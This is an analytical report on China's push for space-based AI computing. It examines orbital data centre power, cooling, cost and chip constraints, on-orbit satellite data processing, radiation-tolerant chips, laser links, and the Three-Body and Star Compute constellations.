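MIIT's target for 2030 would multiply China's AI computing capacity about sixfold, which would raise electricity demand. Chinese computing centres used 196 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025, 18.1% more than the year before, according to CAICT figures in Yang's April article. CAICT expects 500 to 700 billion kWh by 2030, which implies growth of 21% to 29% a year. Yang cites a higher forecast from the National Energy Administration, 800 billion kWh or about 6% of national consumption, in *构建“天地一张算力网”仍需跨越多重技术挑战* (2026), a report on a space computing forum in Beijing that June.

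Supporters of orbital data centres hope to relieve power demand by using the nearly constant sunlight of the dawn–dusk orbit, where satellites also need no land or cooling water. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates that a solar panel in this orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. Google's researchers estimate up to eight times as much, but they compare it with a panel at middle latitudes. Most of the gain comes from longer hours of sunshine, since sunlight above the atmosphere is only about a third stronger than on the ground at noon on a clear day.

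Guan (2026) reports in *竞逐太空计算赛道，中国抢先“落子”* that Zhang Tao, a Beihang University professor and NPC deputy, called space computing the ultimate solution to the computing bottleneck. At the June forum, the state-owned operator China Mobile said that computing on the ground was nearing its energy and heat limits. It added that cooling uses almost half the electricity of a very large computing cluster, whereas satellites could release their heat into surroundings at about −270 °C.

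The cooling figure looks too high for new facilities. According to MIIT, new large data centres in China use 1.25 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone, so cooling, lighting and everything else take about a fifth of the total. That share may be closer to half in older or badly run centres, but it makes more sense to compare an orbital data centre with a new one on the ground.

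### What a one-megawatt satellite would need

At the Earth's distance from the sun, each square metre that faces the sun receives about 1,361 watts. The size of a satellite's solar array depends on how much of that its cells turn into electricity:

array area = power needed ÷ (1,361 W/m² × efficiency)

Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away from the chips. A satellite has neither around it, so its heat can leave only as infrared radiation, at a rate that follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

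heat radiated = emissivity × σ × T⁴ × area

Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that compares a surface with a perfect radiator. σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. T is the surface temperature in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273).

*Orbital Data Centers* applies both formulas to a satellite that supplies 1 megawatt (MW) to its computers, enough for about eight modern AI server racks. The table goes through the paper's assumptions step by step.

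| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total power | 1 MW for computers, plus 25% for pumps, power conversion, steering and communications | 1.25 MW |
| Array, before losses | 300 W of electricity per m², or 22% of the sunlight | 4,170 m² |
| Array, after electrical losses and brief periods of shadow | 8% lost between panel and computer; sunlight 95% of the time; batteries return 90% of their charge | 4,790 m² |
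| Array, allowing for ageing | Cells keep 85% of their output at the end of the satellite's life | 5,640 m² |
| Heat radiated per m² | 350 K (77 °C), emissivity 0.9, 85% of the ideal view of space | 651 W |
| Net heat removed per m² | Radiator absorbs 150 W from the sun, the Earth and the satellite itself | 501 W |
| Radiator | 1.25 MW ÷ 501 W/m² | 2,500 m² |

The array and radiator together would cover a little more than a football pitch. They would weigh about 29 tonnes, and the satellite's structure, propulsion, shielding and other equipment would bring the total to between 34 and 59 tonnes. The total excludes batteries, on the assumption that the satellite would hardly need any in this orbit.

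The radiator area needed depends strongly on temperature, because the heat radiated rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. With everything else the same, a radiator at 300 K (27 °C) would need about 6,200 m², more than the solar array, while one at 370 K (97 °C) would need only about 1,900 m². Engineers therefore want to run the radiator hot, but the chips must be hotter still for heat to flow from them to it. A radiator at 77 °C already leaves little room for the temperature differences between chip, cold plate, coolant and panel.

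van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, reaches a smaller radiator with a simpler calculation. It takes 370 K as the radiator temperature, treats the surface as a perfect radiator and ignores heat from the sun and the Earth. On those terms, 1.25 MW needs only about 1,200 m², less than half the area in the table. The calculation is a useful lower limit. The 370 K figure comes from a remark by Elon Musk about the temperature that AI chips can run at, so it leaves no difference between the chip and the radiator.

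### Space does not cool for free

Many people who promote space computing talk as if the cold of space would cool the computers by itself. Li Jie of CAICT spoke of making efficient use of the "deep cold" background of the universe. NTU Singapore's *Proposal for carbon-neutral data centres in space* (2025) cites "free cooling" as a benefit, and Chinascope's *China Advances “Space Computing” to Support Future AI and Data Needs*, a summary of a People's Daily article, lists "natural cooling in space" among the long-term savings.

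The cold of space does help somewhat. A radiator on the ground absorbs heat from its surroundings (about 420 watts per square metre if they are at 20 °C), while deep space sends back practically nothing. But cold surroundings only cool something quickly if heat can escape easily, and a vacuum insulates so well that thermos flasks use one to keep coffee hot. A satellite in low orbit also absorbs heat from the Earth, which fills much of the view on one side.

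Cooling in orbit saves water and electricity, but the operator has to build, launch and unfold thousands of square metres of radiator, and keep it working when small pieces of debris puncture it. Li Hongge, a Beihang University professor, told the June forum that an ordinary AI chip could burn out within minutes in orbit without a dedicated cooling system, and that such a system adds to the satellite's size, weight and launch cost. According to Yang's June article, a high-performance computing satellite gives off 10 to 100 times as much heat as a traditional one.

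The cost of this cooling is less certain. NSDPI cites an estimate that heat rejection accounts for more than a third of an orbital data centre's operating costs. Forethought puts cooling hardware at 2% to 5% of the total cost, which is less than a ground data centre spends on cooling over a similar period. These are shares of different totals, and Forethought also assumes much better radiators. Its carbon-fibre panels would remove 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with 100 in the example above and about 13 for radiators of the International Space Station era. Prototypes have shown that the materials conduct heat well enough, but nobody has flown radiators this good on the scale of a data centre.

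At the April conference, Lu Jianhua, a Tsinghua professor who directs a national laboratory for space networks, warned that people working on space computing should first study the heat problem thoroughly and should not rush to launch satellites until they had solved it.

Liu Yaoqi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology largely agreed with Lu. Liu described a series of connected problems, including getting heat out of the chip, the softness of the thermal pads, the tiny channels in the cold plate and the reliability of the pump. Each needs a lot of testing. Solving one may not help much if another fails, and nobody can send a technician to replace a pump in orbit.

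*“天降算力”还需多久？* (2026), an article in MIIT's newspaper China Electronics News, gave a more confident assessment, saying that China had made a series of breakthroughs in fields including space power and heat control, and that tests continued to confirm that the engineering was feasible. Google's researchers are more reserved about their own project and leave heat management for future tests in space. The innovation centre for space computing in Beijing has made power and heat one of its research topics, according to Zhou.

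*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes avoiding a separate radiator by spreading chips behind the solar cells, in panels of one to four square metres. The back of each panel would serve as the radiator, so heat would have only a short way to travel. The basic physics is encouraging, because a thin flat panel that absorbs sunlight on one side and radiates equally well from both would settle at about 58 °C, whether or not the energy passes through chips on the way. The chips would run somewhat hotter than that, and heat from the Earth would raise the temperature a little. Communication between chips would be harder, because they would be spread over a large area and have to exchange data over longer distances, which is probably why the design is for inference.

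Lu's advice is sound for large orbital data centres but too strict for test satellites. Engineers can test a cooling system in a vacuum chamber on the ground, but they also need to know how it performs after years of radiation, debris and changing sunlight. A few small satellites can test this cheaply, and it would be a mistake to order thousands before seeing the results.

### One gigawatt is a month of growth

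The Beijing company Orbital Chenguang aims to put a gigawatt of computing in orbit, a huge goal for a space company. Running continuously for a year, it would use 8.76 billion kWh, which is between 1.3% and 1.8% of CAICT's forecast of electricity demand for 2030 and 1.1% of the National Energy Administration's.

The energy agency expects computing to add an average of more than 100 billion kWh to electricity demand each year until 2030. A one-gigawatt orbital data centre would offset about a month of that growth. Covering a tenth of CAICT's lower forecast would take nearly six gigawatts of orbital capacity.

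If the one-megawatt example scales up in proportion, a one-gigawatt system would need 5.6 square kilometres of solar panels and 2.5 square kilometres of radiators. It would weigh 34,000 to 59,000 tonnes, roughly 80 to 140 times the weight of the International Space Station. Peng Fujun, who runs a Chinese company developing power systems for satellites, told the June forum that solar arrays of this size would take many launches and assembly in orbit. Peng also said the flexible arrays now replacing rigid ones have too many hinges and are not reliable enough. A constellation of smaller satellites would avoid the assembly, but each satellite would need its own engines, steering and communications equipment.

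These satellites would also have to be replaced about every five years, and over time 7,000 to 12,000 tonnes of old ones would burn up in the atmosphere each year. Van Berkel cites an American government agency's simulation of 10,000 tonnes a year, in which aluminium oxide from the satellites changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by about 1.5 °C. Saving land and water on the ground would therefore cause other environmental damage, which scientists are only beginning to estimate.

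Much of the demand may be unable to move to orbit. Training a large model requires thousands of racks to combine their results repeatedly over very fast connections. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar power. If each network were split in half, about 28,800 terabytes a second could pass between the halves on the ground, but only 2 to 10 terabytes a second in orbit, using laser links like Starlink's today. By this rough model, training would cost over 100 times as much in orbit. Faster links would narrow the gap. Google's researchers have sent 800 gigabits a second each way across a laboratory bench and want links more than ten times as fast, with satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart.

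Inference is a better candidate than training. A satellite with enough chips could answer users' questions by itself, and van Berkel thinks this is promising. NSDPI instead predicts that training will move to orbit early because it tolerates delay. But for training, the delay between the ground and the satellite matters much less than the traffic between satellites.

China Mobile seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about training, and it is even more cautious about inference. It gave the strain on ground data centres as its reason for looking to space, but the plan it presented in June would keep the most power-hungry work on the ground, including training and running large models. The satellites would process raw data from space and serve places that ground networks don't reach.

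### How much more does it cost?

Song Zhengji estimated that computing costs about ten times as much in space as on the ground, but the press coverage does not include a calculation. To close that gap in the ten years or so that Song suggested, orbital costs would have to fall by about 21% a year if ground costs stayed the same. The People's Daily article that Chinascope summarises gives a timeline of about 15 years, which would require a fall of 14% a year from the same starting point. Under both estimates, costs would reach parity well after the current five-year plan ends.

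Independent studies give more detail, but their results vary widely. NSDPI uses a cost model by Andrew McCalip that excludes the cost of chips. Forethought includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware in both its orbital and ground-based estimates. The table shows both studies' estimates for one gigawatt over five years.

| Study and launch price | Orbit ($ billion) | Ground ($ billion) | Computing hardware |
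|---|---|---|---|
| NSDPI, $1,600 per kg | 135.6 | 16.6 | Excluded |
| NSDPI, $30 per kg and much better satellites | 15.4 | 16.6 | Excluded |
| Forethought, $250 per kg | 48.2 | 37.6 | Included |
| Forethought, $100 per kg and lighter equipment | 35.0 | 37.6 | Included |
| Forethought, $50 per kg and much lighter equipment | 30.3 | 37.6 | Included |

NSDPI's first row gives a ratio of about eight to one, close to Song's. Adding Forethought's figure for computing hardware to both sides would lower the ratio to just under four to one, because the chips cost the same in orbit as on the ground. The model also assumes that satellites are in sunlight only 60% of the time. In a dawn–dusk orbit, fewer satellites could do the same work, which might cut the orbital cost by about a third.

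Even if launches cost $1 per kilogram, the orbital data centre in the same model would still cost $58.9 billion, more than three times as much as one on the ground. To reach parity, satellite hardware would also have to cost less than half as much per watt and produce nearly three times as much power per kilogram, with far fewer chip failures.

Forethought is more optimistic mainly because it expects satellites to become much cheaper. At $100 per kilogram, everything except the computing hardware comes to $9.4 billion, less than half of what NSDPI's first estimate allows for satellite hardware alone. Mass production might bring costs down that far, but nobody has built such satellites. Forethought does count the cost of having no repair crew. It assumes an orbital data centre loses about 9% of its computing capacity a year, so the operator must buy roughly 40% more launches and supporting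 hardware over the data centre's lifetime.

Google's paper on its Suncatcher project, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, is the best-known source for a launch-price threshold. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) calculate that at $200 per kilogram, the cost of launching the power supply for a satellite like Starlink's, spread over five years, would be about $810 per kilowatt per year. American data centres spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year on electricity. At the recent price of $3,600 per kilogram, launch would cost $14,700 per kilowatt per year.

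The paper's comparison at the $200 figure covers the launch but not the cost of building the satellite, and the researchers say that it is not a full economic analysis. It therefore doesn't show that orbital data centres would break even at that price, although the figure is often quoted that way. The Starlink satellite in the calculation weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt and has no AI servers to cool. At the 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of the one-megawatt example, launch would cost about $1,400 to $2,400 per kilowatt per year, which is still within the American range for electricity but no longer near the bottom.

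Google's researchers think launch prices could reach $200 a kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX's prices keep falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. That would take around 180 flights a year of its giant Starship rocket. Chinese companies can't count on Starship, and launching a kilogram in China costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $7,000 to $14,000.

*Orbital Data Centers* applies a stricter test by counting the cost of both launch and construction. For a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the two together would have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to match the cost of the buildings, power equipment and cooling of an American data centre. At SpaceX's list price, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram. Communications, operations and early failures would lower the limit further.

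Electricity is a small part of the cost of a data centre. Van Berkel estimates that a gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35 to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, of which $0.6 billion is for energy. Free electricity would save about $3 billion over five years, or 5% to 8% of the total cost. An orbital data centre would also do without transformers, backup generators and chillers, which cost far more than the electricity. But it would need solar arrays and radiators instead, and these make satellites heavy and expensive.

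### Electricity or chips?

The case for orbital data centres is strongest where a company has the money and the chips but must wait years for a power connection. American studies often start from this problem. *Orbital Data Centers*, for example, compares computing in orbit with the wait for new power at an American data centre, and says that other countries need their own figures for costs and delays. Even in the United States, Forethought doubts that power is a fundamental limit, because companies willing to pay more can build their own supply from gas, solar panels and batteries.

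China appears to have less of a problem with total supply. The National Energy Administration's forecast implies national consumption of about 13,000 billion kWh in 2030, so even if computing used 800 billion kWh, 94% would remain for other users. The 110 gigawatts of nuclear power targeted in the Outline would alone produce around 870 billion kWh a year if the reactors ran 90% of the time. Other users will need most of that electricity, but the target shows that China is used to building on this scale.

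Supplying a particular data centre can still be difficult, which is one reason for the East Data, West Computing programme. Solar panels also need storage to supply power at night. New transmission lines and battery plants may be expensive, but engineers already know how to build them.

China's AI computing capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, so electricity can hardly be holding the country back today. The new capacity also needed chips, which is a reason not to exaggerate the chip shortage. However, American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chen, Song and Zhang list high launch costs and the limits of China's high-performance chips among the obstacles to space computing.

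Moving data centres to orbit would not ease a shortage of chips and would probably worsen it. An orbital data centre needs the same processors as one on the ground, or versions that can withstand radiation. On the ground, a technician can repair a failed power supply or cooling loop so the chips can be used again, but in orbit such a failure may mean losing the whole satellite, including chips that still work. At Forethought's loss rate of 9% a year, only about 62% of the original capacity would remain after five years, although some of the lost chips would have failed on the ground too.

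Less efficient chips are also a bigger handicap in space than on the ground. If a Chinese chip needs twice as much electricity as an American one for the same job, a ground data centre can buy more electricity, which is a small part of its costs. A satellite would need twice the solar panels and radiators, which its operator would have to launch. NSDPI cites an estimate that orbital data centres are up to 250% more sensitive to improvements in energy efficiency than those on the ground. For now, orbital data centres would save China electricity, whose supply it can expand quickly, but use up chips and rocket launches, which are harder for it to get.

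Supporters have a better argument for the years after 2030. If demand kept growing at the rate the National Energy Administration expects up to 2030, China's computing centres would use about 3,300 billion kWh in 2035, a quarter of what the whole country is likely to use in 2030. Finding sites and grid connections for that much new power would be a serious problem even for China, and launches may be much cheaper by then. But demand could grow that much only if the shortage of advanced chips eased first.

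## What is gained by processing data in orbit?

Zhao Ce's other two advantages, real-time processing and wide coverage, don't depend on cheap solar power, so they could exist even if nobody builds a large orbital data centre.

### A terabyte through a ten-minute window

*AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two research satellites of the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications (BUPT) contact the ground four to six times a day, for about ten minutes each time. Everything a satellite records between contacts has to wait on board.

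As an illustration, suppose a satellite has recorded one terabyte of images and transmits at 1 gigabit per second. A terabyte is 8,000 gigabits, so:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 133 minutes

That would take more than 13 ten-minute passes, or over two days even at six passes a day. If the satellite analysed the images itself and sent a 1-megabyte list of ship positions, the transmission would take less than a hundredth of a second. An operator could also rent more ground stations or buy a faster radio, but both cost money, and as cameras improve there is more data to send.

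Li Chao, an engineer at Zhejiang Lab, told China Daily that a remote-sensing satellite can generate about 100 terabytes a day. At 1 gigabit per second, six ten-minute contacts a day would carry just 0.45% of that. But to produce that much, a satellite would have to record over 9 gigabits every second, day and night, and an ordinary camera captures little in the dark, so Li's figure is probably closer to a maximum than an average. His prediction of 300,000 terabytes a day by 2032 is therefore likely to be too high, because he multiplies that figure by 3,000 satellites.

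Processing data in orbit reduces how much must be sent to the ground, but the software has to be uploaded, often over a connection much slower than the downlink. The BUPT satellites receive tens to hundreds of kilobits per second. At 200 kilobits per second, a typical image-analysis program packaged with everything it needs takes 10.7 hours to upload, spread over about two weeks of passes. Li and colleagues built an update system, SateLight, that sends only the parts that have changed. Across ten applications, it cut transmission time by an average of 57% compared with the best existing method, and it can upload a small correction in seconds.

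A new AI model is harder to send. One with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 89 hours to upload at 200 kilobits per second, or three to four months of passes. ADAspace uploaded a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to satellites already in orbit in November 2025, according to Phoenix's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). Either ADAspace's uplink is much faster than BUPT's or the company chose a small version of the model.

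### From hours to seconds

Xie Lina of CAICT said that computing satellites linked by laser to observation satellites could cut the time for disaster warnings from several hours to a few seconds (quoted in Deng and Li, 2026, *Proyecto chino “Cómputo Estelar” completa pruebas de entrenamiento de modelos de IA*).

Before a forest fire warning can go out, a satellite has to arrive over the fire, take a picture, wait for a ground station and transmit the data, and then somebody has to analyse it. An onboard computer shortens the transmission and the analysis, but not the wait for a ground station. With four to six passes a day, the gaps average four to six hours, so a satellite could spot a fire in seconds and still take hours to deliver the warning. Xie's version avoids this wait by relaying the warning through other satellites until one can reach the ground, so much of the time saved would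 come from communications.

There is still the wait for a satellite to arrive. Li Chao estimates that a network of about 1,000 satellites, which Zhejiang Lab hopes to have by 2032, could revisit any point on Earth roughly every three minutes. With a dozen or so satellites, the wait is far longer and may well be the largest part of the delay in detecting a new fire or flood.

The best published example of "hours to seconds" comes from astronomy. Two of the Three-Body satellites carry X-ray detectors that look for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from violent events in distant galaxies. *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (Dai, 2026) reports that an onboard model identifies the bursts with 99% accuracy, cutting the data sent to Earth from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes and the processing time from hours to seconds. Speed matters because other telescopes have to turn towards a burst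 before it fades. But the time saving covers only the processing, and Dai doesn't report how long an alert took to reach an astronomer.

The claim for weather forecasts is less certain. A satellite that joined the Three-Body constellation on 24 July 2026 carries models meant to produce forecasts in minutes instead of hours. *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (Zhejiang Online, 2026) quotes Wang Zhi, who leads the constellation's technical group, as saying that the satellite could in theory send down a forecast every time it passes over China. He was speaking on launch day, before there were any results. Conventional forecasts come out four times a day and combine readings from ground stations, balloons and many satellites, so a forecast based on one satellite's latest orbit may be quicker but worse.

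Tests with general-purpose models have taken more than a few seconds. ADAspace's Qwen3 took just under two minutes to answer a question from start to finish, Xinhua reported in April. In a video test with China Telecom, ADAspace completed the security check, upload, computing and return of the result within one orbit, or about an hour and a half.

Small satellites also have trouble computing continuously. When Li and colleagues ran a model with 2 billion parameters on a BUPT satellite, the device reached its shutdown temperature in 48 seconds, but answering a question about a video can take several minutes. Ordinary software lost its work at each shutdown and finished none of the requests. Software that saved its progress finished most of them, though one request needed two restarts. Saving progress is useful, but with these interruptions the system can hardly answer users in real time.

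### Is 90% of the data wasted?

Supporters often say that 90% of satellite data goes unused, but they don't all mean the same thing. Yang's April article says that 90% of remote-sensing data has not been effectively developed and used. Li Chao told a Space Day forum in April, according to Xinhua, that up to 90% of the data generated in space is lost and never effectively processed, and told China Daily in July that less than 10% can be effectively used. Dai's article says that less than a tenth of the useful data can be sent to the ground. None of these reports explains where the figure comes from. Li Chao's laboratory is also promoting a constellation to solve the problem.

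The differences in wording affect the case for processing in orbit. An onboard computer can help if the images never leave the satellite. But if they reach the ground and sit in an archive because nobody has the staff or a reason to look at them, the shortage is of analysts or customers, which is easier to fix on Earth. Losing some images also does no harm, because many show only clouds. The European Space Agency's Φsat-1 used AI to discard cloudy images before transmission, and the newest Three-Body satellites are supposed to interrupt a task when clouds block the view and try again later.

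The bottleneck is real, and a loss of 90% is easy to believe for a satellite whose instrument produces very large amounts of data. But there is too little evidence for 90% as an average across all satellites to base an investment decision on it.

On-orbit processing also creates a new way to lose data, because software on the satellite selects what to discard. *Orbit-AWARE* (2026) describes how a model can become less reliable as conditions change and start to suppress critical observations or fill the downlink with unimportant ones. Engineers on the ground might not notice, because the satellite has deleted the images that would reveal the mistake. The paper proposes always sending down a sample that the model has not selected. In a case study based on disaster images, with enough downlink capacity for 10% of the data, its method delivered 14.3% more critical observations than a simpler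 system of rules.

Small models are also less accurate. *Enabling Near-realtime Remote Sensing via Satellite-Ground Collaboration of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models on questions about satellite images, using a small computer on the ground to imitate a satellite. The largest model that fit on this computer had 2 billion parameters and scored 55.9%, while a 7-billion-parameter model that would have to run on the ground scored 68.0%. Newer satellites have room for larger models, so this gap should narrow. For now, it often makes sense for the satellite to send an early warning and for a larger model on the ground to check the images later.

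### Coverage with and without computing

Zhou's article says that a finished space computing network would cover almost 100% of the globe without being limited by optical fibre and base stations. At a forum that Xinhua covered in April, Yan Zhiyong of China Telecom's cloud company said that 70% of the world's land and 95% of its oceans had no network.

A communications satellite can fill those coverage gaps without doing any computing for its users. A ship in the mid-Pacific can already send a question through a satellite internet service to a data centre on land and get an answer back. Computing in orbit helps only if it gets the answer back faster, saves scarce bandwidth or keeps working when the satellite can't reach the ground.

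Simulations in *Bridging the Future Digital Divide with Space Cloud Network Infrastructure* (Zhao Kanglian, 2026) suggest that processing data in orbit can reduce delays, depending on the network's design. Zhao, a researcher at Nanjing University, presented them to an internet standards meeting in Shenzhen. With 48 data-centre satellites built into one layer of the Starlink network, 90% of users could reach a computer in less than 12 milliseconds, compared with Starlink's target of 20 milliseconds using data centres on the ground. With 45 data-centre satellites in a separate constellation, the delay was up to 40 milliseconds.

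Saving 8 milliseconds would make little difference to someone using a chatbot, which takes much longer to generate a reply. The gain should be larger in places thousands of kilometres from the nearest data centre. Even there, an onboard computer is useful only if the user has a good connection to the satellite.

In mid-March 2026, ADAspace tested controlling a robot with a model running on a satellite. The model turned an operator's instructions into commands, which reached the robot through a gateway running OpenClaw, a program for AI agents. The robot carried them out and reported back, and the system passed all 19 of CAICT's tests. ADAspace's chief operating officer, Liu Jingjing, said the method could keep robots working in rescue operations, at sea and in unmanned mines. The test showed that the system works, but it did not show that the satellite was the best place for the model. A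 robot that can receive commands from a satellite could usually receive them through that satellite from a computer on the ground, or carry a small model itself.

The video test with China Telecom makes a better case for combining the two. *国星宇航联合中国电信完成首次智传网调用太空算力* (STAR Market Daily, 2026) reports that the system compressed high-definition video about 40-fold into a stream of tokens, the small units that AI models work with. A satellite rebuilt the video and sent it back to Earth. The partners say this works over connections of less than 100 kilobits per second, so a ship with a weak transmitter might be able to send usable pictures. Because a model reconstructs the images, users would need to know how often it gets details wrong, especially if they are doctors or rescue teams.

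Actual coverage is still low. BUPT opened a space computing cloud for regular use in August 2026, with service coverage above 10%, according to Global Times' *World's first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026). The article doesn't define coverage, which could refer to area, time or something else.

### Radiation-tolerant chips

Radiation-tolerant chips are one of two technologies the ministry singled out for development. In space, fast charged particles from the sun, distant stars and the Earth's radiation belts pass through chips and leave trails of electric charge that can flip a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. AI models tolerate many of these errors but fail badly when one hits the wrong place. If a model stores the number 0.5 in the common 32-bit format, a flip in the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, but a flip in the most sensitive bit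 turns it into a number with 39 digits.

A particle can also open a path for a large current, which may burn out the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Over the years, radiation damages the chip's material, so transistors leak more current and eventually stop working.

Engineers have several defences:

- **Shielding** stops some of the particles, but it adds weight, and the most energetic ones can produce a spray of new particles inside it.
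- **Error-correcting memory** stores extra bits with which it can find and repair a flipped one. The computer also rereads its memory regularly, to repair single errors before a second one makes them uncorrectable.
- **Redundancy** means doing the same work more than once. With three copies of a circuit, two can outvote a faulty third, at about three times the cost in chip area and power.
- **Hardened chips** have circuits designed to resist radiation. They are reliable but usually years behind commercial chips in speed, and few AI programs run on them.

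Many designers combine these methods. A hardened processor steers the satellite and protects its power supply, while ordinary AI chips do the heavy computing and restart when something goes wrong. The Chinese company Zhongke Tiansuan used industrial-grade chips with redundancy, error correction and recovery software in a computer that has spent more than 1,000 days in orbit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech firms race to build AI computing capabilities in space* (2025).

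Li and colleagues flew even cheaper hardware on BUPT-1, which orbited at about 490 kilometres. It carried two Raspberry Pi boards, the kind hobbyists use, and two small AI accelerators, none of them hardened against radiation. Over several months the team saw no radiation errors, but overheating stopped tasks twice. They conclude that work on heat and power should come first in low orbit.

This is good evidence that a small satellite can manage without special chips for a while, but weaker evidence for a large constellation, because thousands of chips over five years would be exposed to many more radiation strikes than four devices over a few months. Radiation also tends to increase with altitude in this region, and ADAspace plans orbits of up to 1,000 kilometres. The ministry is probably right to support tougher chips, but the first uses of on-orbit processing needn't wait for them.

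Claims of success sometimes come early. The other satellite launched on 24 July carries a graphics processor from the Chinese company MetaX. That evening, less than twelve hours after the launch, Zhejiang Online quoted an executive at a partner company as saying that the mission had verified the chip's reliability in orbit.

### Laser links and satellites that can't talk to each other

Laser links are the other technology the ministry chose. A laser beam spreads much less than a radio beam, so more of its energy reaches the receiver and it can carry more data, but it is also harder to aim. A beam that widens by 15 millionths of the distance it travels is only 15 metres across after 1,000 kilometres. A satellite crossing its path at 7.5 kilometres per second moves 25 metres before the light arrives, so the sender must aim at where the receiver will be. The two satellites first turn their terminals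 roughly towards each other, search for each other's light and then use fast-moving mirrors to keep the beam steady while the spacecraft vibrate.

Li and colleagues report that current links carry around 100 gigabits per second. Xinhua reported that the Beijing company Laser Starcom has reached 400 gigabits per second between two satellites launched in November 2024. At that rate, the terabyte in the earlier example would take 20 seconds to transfer.

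A common design connects each satellite to four neighbours, two in the same orbit and two in adjacent ones. Neighbours in the same orbit stay in roughly the same position relative to each other, but links between orbits break and form again as the satellites move. Because orbits are predictable, the network can calculate hours or days ahead which links will exist. If the next link isn't available yet, a satellite can store the data and forward it later.

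Sending data to the ground remains the bottleneck, because clouds block lasers and stations are few. If laser downlinks become reliable, they will weaken part of the case for on-orbit processing. At 100 gigabits per second, the target in MIIT's communications plan, a satellite could send down a terabyte in 80 seconds, well within a single pass. Only the most prolific instruments would still produce too much data for the link. Li Chao's figure of 100 terabytes a day would take 133 minutes to send, more than the contact time most satellites get.

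Fast links are also of little use between satellites that use different protocols. At the April conference Wang Shangguang, who heads BUPT's computer science school and co-wrote *AI Infrastructure in Space*, complained that there was one network in the sky and another on the ground, with too many incompatible protocols. According to Yang's article, Wang also called the satellites silly, sluggish and dull-witted stars with unequal abilities that struggled to work together. Satellites had too little computing power and could not use the computing power on the ground. Wang proposed coordinating everything from hardware to operating systems and algorithms.

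Wang's criticism is serious for a plan like Xie's, in which computing satellites serve observation satellites that other organisations may own. The criticism also fits the record so far. *On-Orbit Space AI* (2026), a survey, describes the practical demonstrations as single-spacecraft work, and all three experiments that Li and colleagues report used one satellite at a time. Common standards like those Zhao Ce called for would help.

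The Three-Body team has gone further than most. *三体计算星座* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the team's satellites shared a task on 6 February 2026. They collected and processed images, passed data to one another, ran a model that picked out bodies of water despite the ice on them, and sent down the result. All three satellites belonged to the same project, so they did not have to overcome the incompatibility that worries Wang.

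### What has flown

The Three-Body constellation and ADAspace's Star Compute programme began with the same launch on 14 May 2025, which carried 12 satellites into orbit for ADAspace and Zhejiang Lab. Each organisation counts these satellites as the start of its own network, so adding the two projects' totals counts them twice.

Companies measure the computing capacity of these satellites in POPS. One POPS is a million billion operations per second, so a thousand POPS is a billion billion operations per second, the same number as in one EFLOPS.

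| Project | Satellites by early December 2026 | Capacity | Tests | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | 12 from May 2025, 2 from July 2026 | 5 POPS for the first 12 | 20 AI models; fire, water and gamma-ray bursts | About 100 satellites by 2027, 1,000 by 2032 |
| Star Compute | The same 12, and 8 from October 2026 | Nearly 50 POPS | Robot control, video, AI training | About 1,000 satellites by 2030, 2,800 by 2035 |

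The largest of Three-Body's models has 8 billion parameters and analyses satellite images. On 12 November 2025, during routine imaging, another model detected a fire in north-west China, marked the extent of the flames and smoke, and identified straw burning as the probable cause. The published accounts don't include how quickly the warning arrived or how many false alarms the model raises.

ADAspace launched eight satellites on 14 October 2026. Six carry computers from the Shanghai company Dongfang Tiansuan (2026), each rated at about 2 POPS with 16 terabytes of storage. Another, Libra, is rated at 32 POPS. Together with the 5 POPS from 2025, this makes 49 POPS, which matches the company's total. Libra provides about two-thirds of the constellation's capacity.

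Libra also trained an AI model continuously for 45 minutes and 33 seconds, and the model's error fell steadily. The company says it tested training and inference with Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model. Alibaba had already trained that model on the ground, so Libra was adjusting it rather than training a model from scratch. ACN Newswire's *CAICT Tests Confirm Adaspace's In-Orbit Training World Record* (2026), which carries the company's announcement, says CAICT found the approach "initially feasible". CAICT is a useful check on the company's figures, but not a fully independent one, because it co-hosted the conference where ADAspace announced the robot test.

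In little more than a year, ADAspace has gone from running small models to training on a satellite about as powerful as one or two large AI servers. Star Compute's 50 POPS is still tiny compared with China's AI computing capacity on the ground, which was 1,882 EFLOPS in March, or nearly 38,000 times as much. The ground figure is probably also measured at a higher precision. Even the finished Three-Body network of 1,000 satellites would have 1,000 POPS, or about one EFLOPS, according to Dai. Xinhua's English report gives a figure a hundred times higher, probably because of a mistranslated Chinese numeral.

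Progress in adding satellites has been slower. In April, ADAspace said it would launch its second and third groups of satellites in 2026. By early December, it had launched only one batch of these, which *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026) describes as the first of the second group. Three-Body would need more than 80 further satellites to reach its 2027 goal.

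### Tests and paid services

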